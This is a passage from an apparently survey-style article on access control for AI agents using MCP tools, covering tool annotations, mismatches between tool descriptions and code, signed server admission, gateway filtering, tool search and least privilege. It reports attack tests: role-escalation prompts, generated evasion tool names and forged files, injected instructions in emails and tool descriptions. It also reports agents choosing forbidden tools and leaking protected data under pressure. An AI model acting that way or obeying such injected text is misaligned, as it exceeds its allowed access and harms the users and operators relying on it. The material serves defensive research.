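The maintainers' account lists five open Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) for new annotations or related features. The most relevant to access control is SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it in response to gaps their companies had found when running MCP in production. The Microsoft developer kapil8811 submitted a Python library for SEP-1913 under the title *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. With it, a server could declare how sensitive data is (for example, whether it includes credentials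 or health, financial or personal data), where inputs and outputs go, and how severe a call's outcome could be.

These are much closer to the attributes an ABAC policy needs. For example, the shop could keep the support role away from every tool that handles financial data, which it can't do with the current hints. SEP-1913 would also add annotations to tool responses. According to the summary in Model Context Protocol (2026), the proposal's rules let a session's recorded sensitivity rise but never fall.

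Three smaller proposals would each add one hint: unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint. SEP-1984 proposes a broader set for governance and user interfaces. SEP-1862 would let a client query the server just before a call to learn which annotations apply to that call's arguments. A tool that can both read and delete files would then not have to count as destructive on every call.

Under all of these proposals, the provider would still supply the values, so honest providers could describe their tools in more detail, but false descriptions would be no easier to detect.

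An interest group has been reviewing the proposals since April 2026, but it can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists SEP-1862, SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts, along with a newer proposal on model preferences. It counts six annotation proposals and notes that nobody has yet considered them together. Its open questions include whether to annotate responses and whether annotations should be able to change between calls.

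### How many tools have annotations, and how many are wrong?

Three 2026 studies counted tools without annotations, with very different results:

| Study | Sample | Tools with no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Afsar | 2,766 tools on 195 local servers | 58.8% |
| Trofimov and Novikov | 98,291 tools on 4,838 remote servers | 26.0% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | 1,856 tools | 82.5% |

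The results depend heavily on the sample. When Afsar used a hand-picked set of well-known servers, the figure was 41.5% instead of 58.8%, so studies of popular servers probably overstate how common annotations are. In the census by Trofimov and Novikov, a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Of the remaining tools, 47.2% had no annotations.

Many of the existing annotations are also uninformative. Trofimov and Novikov found destructiveHint on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools were also annotated as read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructiveHint that applied, and only 3.1% had one that marked them as destructive.

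These counts cover what providers declare. Checking whether the declarations are true requires reading the code, which Yao and colleagues did for a sample of tools from 1,000 repositories in the official registry. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step in the server, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 88%. The missing hints are harmless if the client applies the defaults.

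The dangerous cases are destructive tools annotated as safe. They account for the 5.4% of pairs that would still run without approval if applications followed the annotations. When Yao and colleagues added the destructive tools that their automated search had missed, the figure across all 41 applications and kits rose to at least 10.6%. Some of these annotations may be accurate under MCP's narrower meaning of "destructive", since a tool that sends a message doesn't delete anything. Even so, a policy that relies on the annotations would let a noticeable share of destructive tools run without approval.

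### When the code does something else

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared what tools' descriptions claim with what their code does. They call a tool inconsistent when

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

Here Φ is the tool's function and Ψ is the set of its effects on its environment, such as writing files or sending data. The first condition holds when the function in the description differs from the function in the code. The second holds when the code has an effect that the description doesn't mention. An effect that the description mentions but the code never produces doesn't meet the second condition.

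The dataset contains 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers written in Python. Of these tools, 11.3% had no description, perhaps often because the developer didn't realise that the standard kit copies the description from a comment in the code. Another 9.93%, or 1,907 tools, had a description that didn't match the code, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool.

Some of the mismatches would defeat an access policy directly. One tool that places orders on an exchange is described as requiring the user's approval before each order, but its code submits the order immediately. Another is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an external service. A third should only echo a message, but it adds a secret key from the server's settings to the reply.

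Most mismatches are less serious than these. In the largest group, 35.4%, the description overstates what the tool can do, which usually means that the agent picks a tool that doesn't work. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8%, or about 470 tools. That is 2.8% of the tools with descriptions, probably the better figure for judging how often a description omits something that an access policy should cover.

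Shi and colleagues used a language model to make these comparisons, and its answers depended on how they phrased the question. When they asked whether a description was consistent with the code, the model found only 47% of the known mismatches in a hand-labelled sample of 400 tools. When they asked whether it was inconsistent, the model found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no mismatch. In their final method, they ask both questions and have the model settle any disagreement between the answers.

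With this method, 8 of the 200 sampled tools that the model had called inconsistent were fine, and 5 of the 200 that it had called consistent were not. Because the model called far more tools consistent than inconsistent, the second kind of error affects more tools across the whole dataset. If the same error rates hold there, the true number of mismatches is closer to 2,200 than to 1,907.

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 10,240 servers with the descriptions in their README files and manifests. More than half matched fully, but in about 13% the match was below 80%. One server, zerops-mcp, was described as having read-only integration with GitHub but contained a function that changes user records. Another, longport-mcp, offered access to a brokerage, but its documentation didn't mention the functions that submit and cancel real orders.

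The agent's model reads the tool list, not the README, so some of these functions may have honest descriptions there. The finding is more worrying for someone who reads the README to decide whether to allow a server.

### Who else could supply the attributes?

Providers know their tools best, but they can be careless or dishonest. An operator, the organisation that runs the agent, could assign the attributes instead, as could a language model or an independent third party. Here is how the four might classify the shop's create_refund tool:

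| Source | Basis for the label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Knowledge of the code | May make mistakes or lie |
| Operator | Its own policy and what it can learn about the tool | Has to label every tool, often without seeing the code |
| Language model | The description, the code or both | Makes mistakes, and text in its input can mislead it |
| Third party | A review or an identity check | Covers only what it reviewed |

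The operator has the strongest claim to decide what a tool means for its own policy. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, for example, an administrator does all the tagging. This takes work, though, since the remote servers in Trofimov and Novikov's census had a median of 11 tools each, and one server in Afsar's sample had 300.

The operator may also have little information about what a tool does. By August 2026, about half of the servers in the official registry ran only remotely, according to Afsar. Even if a remote server's provider publishes source code, the operator can't easily confirm that the server runs that code. An operator who labels a remote tool may therefore just be repeating the provider's description. Any system that enforces labels, such as the agent access-control framework SEAgent, will enforce the incorrect ones too.

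Language models could do the labelling much more cheaply. When Yao and colleagues had models judge which tools were destructive, two human annotators agreed with 51 of the 56 labels they felt sure about. In the other five cases, the models had called a harmless or reversible action destructive, which is the safer kind of mistake for access control. But these models could read the source code. A model that is given only the description cannot detect a false claim in it, and a hostile description might contain instructions to the model labelling it.

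An independent reviewer could inspect the code and publish the result, but the automated scanners they might use are not yet reliable. Shi and colleagues ran two MCP security scanners on 197 tools with known mismatches. One scanner flagged only 50 of the tools, and the other flagged 21. The test is a little unfair because these scanners look for security risks in general. But scanners also raise false alarms. Afsar cites an earlier study in which researchers checked a sample of scanner alerts by hand and confirmed fewer than half.

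### Attested tool-server admission

A third party can also vouch for a server without reviewing every tool. Metere published a design for this in May 2026, called attested tool-server admission. It works as follows:

1. The server publishes a small signed file at a fixed web address. The file gives the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance, which is the most sensitive level of data it may handle.
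2. Before using the server, the agent's host application downloads the file and runs eight checks, stopping at the first failure.
3. The operator keeps a list of allowed tools for each server. On every call, the host checks the server's clearance again and looks for the tool's exact name on the list. If the name is missing, the host refuses before it sends anything to the server.
4. The host records its decisions in a log that makes later tampering detectable.

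The eight checks in step 2 are:

- The file is readable and describes an MCP server.
- It contains a signature and names the signing key.
- The key is on the operator's list of trusted keys.
- The key hasn't expired.
- The operator has approved the key for the clearance that the file claims.
- The signature matches the file's contents.
- The clearance is high enough for the intended use.
- If the file names particular web hosts, the server is on one of them.

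Clearances have numeric ranks, such as PUBLIC = 0, INTERNAL = 1 and CONFIDENTIAL = 2. A server passes the seventh check if

rank(server's clearance) ≥ rank(required clearance)

The fifth check prevents a signer from granting a higher clearance than the operator allows. If the operator has approved a key only up to INTERNAL, a file that claims CONFIDENTIAL will fail even with a valid signature. Any failure blocks the connection in the strict version of the software, while in the open version the host gives a warning and can continue.

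All 48 of Metere's tests passed. In a larger trial, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list of allowed tools, using tricks such as invisible characters and lookalike letters. It also produced 14,378 forged files. The host rejected every one, and no refused call reached the network.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because any correct implementation would have rejected everything. The list requires an exact match, and the model had no trusted signing key. The tests are more useful for finding bugs. They found one, a weakness in how an earlier version tied a file to its server's web host, which Metere then fixed.

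The signature shows that the holder of a key the operator trusts vouched for this server at this clearance, and that nobody has altered the file since. The key holder may not be independent. In Metere's sample file, the key appears to belong to the server's own publisher. The operator therefore gets an outside opinion only if it trusts the keys of outside reviewers.

The signed fields also don't include the server's tools, their descriptions or their annotations. Suppose the shop's refund server has a valid file and create_refund is on the list of allowed tools. If the tool also sends each customer's details to an advertiser, all eight checks will still pass. Metere states this limit and leaves misbehaviour within the allowed tools to other safeguards. Giving individual tools their own clearances is future work.

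In the deployment that prompted the design, the third party plays no role. Google doesn't publish a signed file for its mail server, so the host skips the eight checks and relies on a manifest that comes with Metere's own software. The protection against deleting every message comes from the operator's list of tools for jobs such as searching and drafting mail.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends that server operators sign their complete tool definitions, which MCP currently delivers unsigned. A client could then confirm that the descriptions and hints came from the operator and that nobody had changed them in transit, but it would still have to decide whether to believe them.

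## Does hiding unauthorised tools from the agent work?

If the shop's administrators have labelled its 12 tools correctly, a gateway can use the labels to keep seven of them off the support agent's list. Such a gateway is the closest modern counterpart to the matchmakers that applied access policies during their search. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Rohith Uppala built one and compared it with the simpler approach of showing the model every tool and telling it which ones it may use.

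Given the role in an agent's signed token and the tags allowed for that role, Uppala's proxy returns this list of tools:

list(role) = { t : tags(t) ∩ allowed(role) ≠ ∅ }

An agent can see a tool if its role is allowed any one of the tool's tags. If create_refund had the tags "orders" and "payments", an agent with access only to "orders" would see it. A stricter rule, tags(t) ⊆ allowed(role), would hide it by requiring access to every tag. The choice of rule made no difference in the experiment because each tool had one tag. The tags also have no hierarchy, so a tool tagged only "refunds" doesn't count as a payment tool, though it would in an ontology that links the two classes.

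### An experiment with 507 tools

Uppala assembled 507 tool definitions for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside its own domain. There were 50 tasks of each of these kinds:

| Kind of task | How it tempts the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Names the forbidden operation | A customer-records agent has to update a client's record and charge the client's card |
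| Indirect | Implies the operation | An analytics agent learns that some users shouldn't have access, and has to revoke it |
| Role escalation | Claims special authority | Somebody who claims to be the CFO tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000 |
| Multi-step | Starts with a harmless request | A developer agent has to merge a fix for the payments software, then test it by charging an account |

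On each task, the model chose from the tools in its own domain and the forbidden one, between 71 and 182 in all. In one condition it had no guidance. In another, the prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. In the last, the proxy removed the forbidden tools. Uppala required the models to choose a tool every time and counted how often they chose a forbidden one:

| Model | All tools visible, no guidance | All tools visible, allowlist in the prompt | Filtered list |
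|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The allowlist helped Llama a great deal and Qwen only a little. On indirect tasks, Qwen's rate of choosing forbidden tools rose from 52% to 58% with the allowlist. Haiku chose no forbidden tools on the multi-step tasks once it had the allowlist, but it still chose them on 22% of the tasks that claimed special authority. Uppala concludes that a model's general ability doesn't predict whether it will obey such a list. That may be true, but three models are too few to establish it.

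The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to produce a list, and 99% of lists took less than 4.5 milliseconds, while a model usually needs at least half a second to respond. Uppala measured this on a single local machine, so a policy store elsewhere on the network would add some delay. Uppala estimates that putting an allowlist in the prompt instead uses about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per request for a registry of 500 tools.

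### How much the experiment shows

The failure rate was 0% because the proxy removed the forbidden tools before any model could choose one. Uppala describes the result as zero "by construction". If this had been an ordinary measurement, 200 tasks without a failure would have been compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

The rates of 48.5–68.5% come from the condition with no instructions, although Uppala's abstract attributes them to models explicitly told not to use the forbidden tools. Those models could not have known that any tool was forbidden. If a model gets a request for a refund and can see a refund tool, choosing that tool is helpful. These rates therefore measure how often the tasks led models to choose forbidden tools when nothing told them not to, and only the rates of 4.0–37.0% measure disobedience.

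Even those figures may be too high for an agent that is free to decline. Uppala required the model to call a tool, so it could obey only by calling a permitted tool that didn't suit the request. In a separate test without that requirement, Haiku had the allowlist and received 100 requests that its permitted tools couldn't fulfil, and it called no tool in 99% of cases. However, the adversarial tasks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could adapt and try again might succeed more often.

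The experiment also used small models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Anthropic has since released Haiku 5.5. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models, so how often they would ignore an allowlist is unknown.

The metric also counts any call to a permitted tool as a success. The shop's support agent may use create_refund, so a refund of £4,000 on the wrong order would score as perfect compliance. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) suggests that such misuse is common. It tested agents with five model configurations in 120 synthetic sessions, in which supposed authority figures put them under pressure. The agent had an explicit privacy restriction in 90 of the sessions, and in 40 of those it still copied protected personal information into the arguments of a tool call. A filter on the tool list could have prevented this only by removing the tool altogether.

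Uppala also assumes an honest registry and a trustworthy issuer of tokens, so the experiment doesn't cover poisoned tool descriptions or wrong tags.

The case for enforcing the rule outside the model holds despite all of these objections. If the proxy leaves a tool off the list and refuses calls to it, the result is the same for every model and every prompt. An operator who relies on instructions has to measure how often the model obeys them again whenever the model changes, and can never be sure that the tests didn't miss an attack that would succeed.

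A similar result holds for agents' memory, from which an agent may retrieve a policy that somebody has since revoked. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five scenarios in which the prompt contained a rule. Agents broke the rule in 116 of 900 trials while the revoked text was still retrievable, and in none once a filter excluded it. A scenario about deleting backups accounted for 83 of the 116 failures, while one about deleting compliance logs had none even without the filter. How well an instruction works seems to depend heavily on the situation as well as on the model.

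### Effects on legitimate work

Uppala also gave the models 140 harmless requests that their permitted tools could fulfil, and let them decide whether to call a tool. These are the shares they completed correctly:

| Model | All tools visible, no guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

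Llama did best with the filtered list, presumably because it had fewer wrong tools to choose from. Qwen did worst with it, completing 17 fewer tasks than with the allowlist. The proxy never blocked a permitted call, so the drop must come from how Qwen responded to the shorter list. It may have become less likely to call any tool. On the 100 impossible requests, Qwen called no tool 35% of the time with the allowlist and 86% of the time with the filtered list.

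Llama had the opposite problem. With the filtered list, it called a tool on 71% of the impossible requests, although no tool on the list could do the job. Such calls waste time if the remaining tools can only read data, but if those tools can send emails or change records, the filter has replaced a forbidden action with an unpredictable one.

Users also need to know when an agent can't help them. With the filtered list, the three models explicitly refused only 22%, 27% and 37% of the impossible requests. Haiku refused less often than with the allowlist (43%), plausibly because a model finds it harder to explain a restriction it can't see. A worse outcome is that the agent behaves as if it had the missing tool, for example by telling a customer that a refund is on its way when it can't issue one. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests for this by asking models to use a tool that isn't there. It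 counts an answer as a hallucination if the model treats the tool as available or gives a result that only the tool could have produced.

### Instructions, blocked calls and hidden tools in practice

Many developers still rely on instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) studied 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A program found 870 security rules in the files, and Yan estimated that built-in controls could enforce between 4% and 16% of them without extra code, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a permission rule can block the command "npm publish", but no built-in control recognises customer secrets in a log. Both rules look the same in the file, so developers can't tell which of them the software will enforce.

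Yan ran no agents, so the study doesn't show how often agents break these rules. The program also missed about a third of the security rules in the files. Still, hiding tools can help such developers only to a limited extent, because most of their rules concern how an agent uses a tool it needs.

Claude Code can hide a tool from the model or block specific calls to it. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context. A narrower rule, such as one against the deletion command rm, leaves the command-line tool visible but blocks matching calls. Claude Code enforces both kinds of rule, regardless of which calls the model generates.

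The same documentation shows that hiding a tool does not always prevent an action, because another tool may be able to do the same thing. Claude Code has a tool for fetching web pages, but an agent without it can still reach any web address through the command line. Similarly, the shop gains little by hiding delete_customer if the agent has a tool that runs arbitrary database commands. An administrator therefore has to tag tools by everything they can do, which is hard for very general tools.

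The name of the allowed_tools list in Anthropic's kit for building agents can also mislead. The list only pre-approves calls, and Anthropic notes that a tool missing from it is still available to the model. To hide a tool, the developer has to deny it.

### Why the call needs its own check

A model can name a tool it has never seen. Researchers call this tool hallucination. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as a call that doesn't fit the available tools or the task. In *ToolRLA* (2026), about 8% of a model's calls initially went to tools that didn't exist, and further training and safeguards cut this to under 1%.

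Most tool names that a model invents match no real tool, so the call fails. But names such as stripe_create_refund are easy to guess, and a model may also pick one up from a document or an email. ToolRLA checks that each name is in the tool registry before running the call. This catches names that don't exist, but a forbidden tool would pass because it is in the registry. The gateway therefore has to check whether the agent is allowed to use the tool.

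This is why Uppala's proxy checks the tags again when a call arrives. If the shop could run only one of the two checks, it should keep the one at call time, because that check stops a forbidden tool from running regardless of how the model got the tool's name.

Another reason for a separate check is that a list can't take account of arguments. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway that evaluates policies outside the agent's code, and made this feature generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its rule for listing tools, set out in AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, amounts to this:

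listed(p, t) exactly when permit(p, t, call, e) = true for at least one possible combination of arguments and circumstances

Here p stands for the requester, t for the tool, and e for the arguments and circumstances. If the shop's policy permits refunds up to £100, create_refund appears on the list because some refunds would be acceptable. A call to refund £4,000 then fails when the gateway checks the amount. AWS warns that a call to a listed tool may still fail.

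The AWS rule errs on the side of showing too many tools, which is sensible when a stricter check follows. It hides only tools that the requester could never use under the current policy. But AWS applies its policies only to tools. MCP servers can also offer prompts and data resources, and the gateway always lets those through.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) applies a narrower permission at the same two points. The server issues a short-lived permission for each request. The gateway combines this permission with its existing policy to filter the tool list before the model plans, then to check the contents of the proposed call.

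### What a filtered list reveals

A tool list filtered by policy also reveals some of that policy. Under the AWS rule, a requester who sees create_refund can infer that the policy would allow at least some refunds. If a colleague's agent has a tool that theirs lacks, they can infer that the policy always denies it to them. Anyone who controls agents in several roles could compare the lists and work out much of the policy on which roles can use which tools.

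Error messages can also expose hidden tools. If a gateway answers "unknown tool" for an invented name and "denied" for a forbidden one, a requester can find hidden tools by guessing names. The sample denial from AWS includes the reason that no policy applies to the request, which distinguishes a missing permission from an explicit ban. *ToolRLA* returns a list of valid tools in response to an unknown name so that the model can correct itself. That works well when every agent has the same tools, but in a gateway with several roles, a list drawn from the whole registry would reveal the tools that filtering had hidden.

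A gateway can avoid revealing that a forbidden tool exists by giving the same answer for forbidden and nonexistent tools, but this makes honest mistakes harder to diagnose. For most companies the leak is probably minor, since knowing a tool's name doesn't help an attacker if the gateway refuses the call. It matters more if the name is sensitive, as with a tool for reviewing customers under investigation. The leak was of little concern in the older designs, because Kagal and colleagues wanted providers to publish their policies anyway.

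### Search over thousands of tools

Companies with large catalogues have a reason to hide tools that has nothing to do with permission. In Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the company estimates that the definitions from five common servers can take up 55,000 tokens before the model does any work. It also reports that models choose less accurately once they have more than 30 to 50 tools. The solution is to let the model search for tools:

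1. The developer sends all the definitions with the request and marks most of them as deferred. There can be up to 10,000 deferred tools.
2. The model initially sees only the search tool and the few tools that aren't deferred.
3. When it needs something else, it searches by text pattern or in plain language.
4. Anthropic's servers compare the search with the tools' names, descriptions and arguments, and add the full definitions of the best matches to the model's context. The default is up to five.
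5. The model calls one of them.

In tests on older models, Anthropic found that tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. According to its documentation for agent developers, tool search is normally on by default.

OpenAI's version, described in *Tool search*, hides less. If a developer defers a single function, the model still sees the function's name and description and lacks only the details of its inputs. If the developer groups functions or puts them on an MCP server, the model sees only the name and description of the group or server until it searches. The developer's own application can also run the search, which OpenAI recommends when the available tools depend on, for example, which customer the agent is working for.

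Deferring a tool doesn't restrict access to it, because the model writes the search and can reach any tool the developer sends. If a search doesn't return create_refund, the model can try different words, and in Anthropic's version it can also raise the number of results to as many as 10,000. A developer who wants to keep a tool from an agent must remove it before sending the request, or run the search in software that checks the agent's permissions.

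Such software can apply permissions before or after it ranks the tools by relevance:

permissions first: Top₅(permitted tools)

ranking first: Top₅(all tools) ∩ permitted tools

Checking permissions before or after ranking keeps forbidden tools from the model, provided that the software finishes both steps before the model sees the results. But suppose the shop has grown to 2,000 tools, and the support agent searches for a way to return a customer's money. The five best matches might be tools for bulk refunds, supplier refunds, chargebacks, payroll corrections and ledger reversals, all forbidden, with create_refund in sixth place. If the software picks the top five before checking permissions, it returns nothing, and the agent can't do a task it has permission to do. The agent could also infer from the empty result that forbidden matches exist. If the software checks permissions first, the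 agent gets create_refund.

Arcade, which runs tools for other companies' agents, filters tools by permission before ranking them. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arcade's gateway limits each search of about 8,200 tools to those on an allowlist, minus any that a further policy excludes. On every call, the gateway checks again that the tool is within this scope and that the user has consented to the service. If consent is missing, the model gets a link that the user can follow to grant it, so showing a tool that the agent can't yet use is more helpful here than hiding it.

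Partee and colleagues, who work for Arcade, tested usefulness and cost but not security. In 304 of 327 sessions, the agent's first search returned every tool the task required. When a required tool was missing, the agent had usually not asked for it, and the ranking caused only one of the 24 missing calls.

PayPal's gateway searches more than 2,000 tools. In *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway*, Saha, Wang and Manoharan (2026) require it to apply each user's permissions inside the search index rather than remove results afterwards. But the gateway searches every active server by default, and an optional setting limits the search to servers that the user has added. The model can normally choose between the two settings. To stop the model from guessing tool names, Saha and colleagues describe putting the instruction "Never guess a tool name" in the tool's description,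 a kind of safeguard that Uppala found unreliable.

Other designs filter tools by risk after ranking or leave permissions to the model. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) adds an optional filter after ranking that allows at most one higher-risk tool in the results. This limits how much risk the agent faces at once, but doesn't check whether the agent is authorised to use that tool. *TRACE* (2026) prompts a language model to exclude tools outside the user's permissions as the first step of its reasoning, so the exclusion depends on the model doing that step correctly.

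Relevance can't substitute for permission in any of these systems. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) points out that a relevant tool can still be premature, unnecessary or unsafe. Uppala's tasks were designed so that the forbidden tool was usually the best match for the request.

The gateway also needs a safe way to fail. Saha and colleagues have the gateway return every tool available through it when PayPal's search index is missing, so that agents can keep working. If the gateway applied a user's permissions only in the index, those restrictions disappear with it. A gateway that also checks permissions on each call would still refuse forbidden calls.

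## How close can attribute policies come to least privilege for a task?

Even with perfect filtering, the support agent keeps two tools that the refund of order 1841 doesn't need, because the shop's policy allows them.

*SkillScope* (2026) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a program should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A conventional program's job is mostly settled when the program is written. An agent gets a new job with every request, so *SkillScope* defines excess privilege relative to the task, which means that an action that is legitimate for one task may be excessive for another.

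### A minimum that only an oracle knows

A formal version comes from Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. Let Θ be all the actions that agents in a system could take. For a user's query q, there is a minimal set of actions that fulfils it:

T_q ⊆ Θ

An agent exceeds least privilege if it takes any action τ with τ ∉ T_q. Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, each with its arguments. For the refund, the set would look like this:

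T_q = { read_order(1841), create_refund(1841, £40), send_email(customer's address, confirmation) }

A refund of £41 is outside the set, and so is a refund of £40 on order 1842.

Ji and colleagues call T_q "oracle-defined" and note that it is often not known in advance. An oracle here is an imaginary source that always gives the right answer. The example shows why a real system can't replace an oracle. Nobody can write out the third action until the agent has read the order, because the order contains the customer's address. The request may be unclear, for instance about whether a refund should include postage. There may also be more than one minimal set, since the agent could get the address from search_customers instead.

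A role, by contrast, stays the same whatever the user asks. A policy that tests only the agent's role and the tool's domain gives the same answer for a refund as for a question about delivery times. If the support agent is to handle all of its work, its role must cover everything that any of its tasks needs:

role permissions ⊇ T_q1 ∪ T_q2 ∪ T_q3 ∪ …

The role therefore approximates least privilege for the job, and the gap between job and task grows as the job becomes more varied.

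### Measuring the excess

The support agent has two tools its task doesn't need, search_customers and read_attachments, but its surplus is far larger when measured by possible effects. Suppose the shop has 10,000 orders and create_refund accepts any whole number of pounds up to £500. The agent can then issue 5,000,000 different refunds, though the task needs only one. Removing the two surplus tools would not reduce that number.

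In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues make the same complaint about OAuth, the standard that lets people give an application access to an account without sharing their password. OAuth typically authorises an operator such as "transfer", although the user's task may imply only "transfer $100 to Bob".

A plain count treats every excess call as equally bad. *Ajar* (2026) instead weights calls by the harm they could do and reports two figures for each defence:

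leakage = harm-weighted share of the excess calls that the defence allows

sufficiency = share of the required calls that the defence allows

Leakage and sufficiency must both be measured, because a defence that blocks everything has no leakage and no sufficiency. *Ajar* measured five defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Two of them differed by less than 0.009 in leakage but by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks completed. Leakage also varied between runs on identical input, so a single test may be misleading.

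It is also possible to measure how much authority an agent uses, as opposed to how much it has. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, score each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, breadth of effect, and persistence. For each dimension,

excess = max(highest level used − level the task needs, 0)

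If a task only requires reading a bug report and the agent edits a file, the edit counts as excess on the first dimension even if it was correct. All of these measures depend on someone deciding beforehand what each task requires. Researchers can do this for a benchmark, but a gateway receiving a new request doesn't have that information.

### How much does a role leave open?

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared permissions for roles with permissions for tasks in an invented company with six departments. There were 15 permissions, weighted 3, 2 or 1 by risk, so an agent with all of them had a score of 31. A classifier, trained on 500 labelled tasks, predicted from a task's description which permissions it needed. The results for another 100 tasks were:

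| How permissions were granted | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks missing a required permission |
|---|---|---|
| By role | 27.9% | 2% |
| By the classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Only if both agreed | 84.4% | 23% |

Permissions that matched every task exactly would have removed at most about 86%, going by Noyan's figures. The role therefore left most of the unnecessary access in place. The classifier came close to that maximum, but it also removed some access that the tasks needed.

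A fixed rule can also be too strict. Noyan tested a ban on combining access to uploaded files with web requests, because an agent with both could leak a document. When the system applied the ban to whole roles, it blocked 28 of the 90 data and analytics tasks. All 28 needed web requests and none needed uploaded files, but every role included access to uploads, so the ban removed web requests.

Attribute policies can come much closer if ordinary software knows what the task is. Suppose the customer requests the refund through a form, and the shop's ticket system records "type = refund". The policy can test that attribute like any other:

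permit if role = support, ticket type = refund, and tool ∈ {read_order, create_refund, send_email}

This rule selects exactly the three tools. It needs no language model, and text in an email can't change the ticket type. But the shop has to write a rule for each type of task, and somebody or something has to classify requests that arrive as free text. The rule also allows the 4,999,999 other refunds unless it restricts argument values.

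### MiniScope

Permissions can also follow the agent's plan. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, do this with OAuth scopes, which are named bundles of the operations, or methods, that an application may call. Their system works as follows:

1. Before any task, MiniScope takes from each service's documentation which methods each scope covers. If one scope covers everything in another and more, MiniScope places it higher in a hierarchy.
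2. The agent turns the user's request into a plan of calls.
3. A solver finds the least costly set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. If the user hasn't granted some of these scopes, MiniScope asks for them much as a phone does. The choices are to allow always, once or for this session, or to refuse.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes. It attaches the user's credentials only to calls that pass, so the agent never holds them.

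The solver's problem in step 3 is

minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v, with at least one selected scope covering each call

where x_v is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if not, and cost(v) is the number of methods that the scope allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always work. If two calls each have their own scope of five methods, and a third scope of eight methods covers both calls, the third is cheaper than the pair. Such overlaps are common: in Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

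In MiniScope, the agent starts with no permissions and requests scopes as its plan develops. When a new step needs more, the solver keeps the scopes already granted and finds the smallest addition. In one example, a user asks for a reply to an email, and the agent first requests read-only access to Gmail. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. When the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks for full access, which gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

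Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Notion and Zoom, each with 32 to 247 methods. It added 1–6% to the time an agent took. For comparison, they gave language models the same plans and lists of scopes and asked for the least privileged choice. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver on 70–83% of requests, and two open models did so on 20–34%. For requests involving several applications, the scopes GPT-5 chose allowed 12% more methods than the solver's, and the scopes Qwen3-30B chose allowed more than twice as many. Using GPT-5 raised the average time for these requests from about 5 seconds to about 20.

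The solver was guaranteed a top score in this comparison because its own answers were the standard. The test does show that ordinary software is suited to matching a finished plan to scopes, but not that the plan fits the task. If the agent's plan contains an unnecessary step, the solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, including that step, and only the user can object.

MiniScope's "smallest" scope is the one that covers the fewest methods, regardless of how much data they reach. In Google Calendar, its hierarchy puts a general scope for reading events below one for reading public events, because the public one covers more methods. Once the user has granted a scope, MiniScope doesn't restrict calls within it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still get the agent to use a permitted tool with different arguments, such as another recipient for an email.

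They also ran the solver on nine connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered for outside services, and found that six requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, asked for scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods let it change and delete email, although it advertised only reading.

### AgenTRIM

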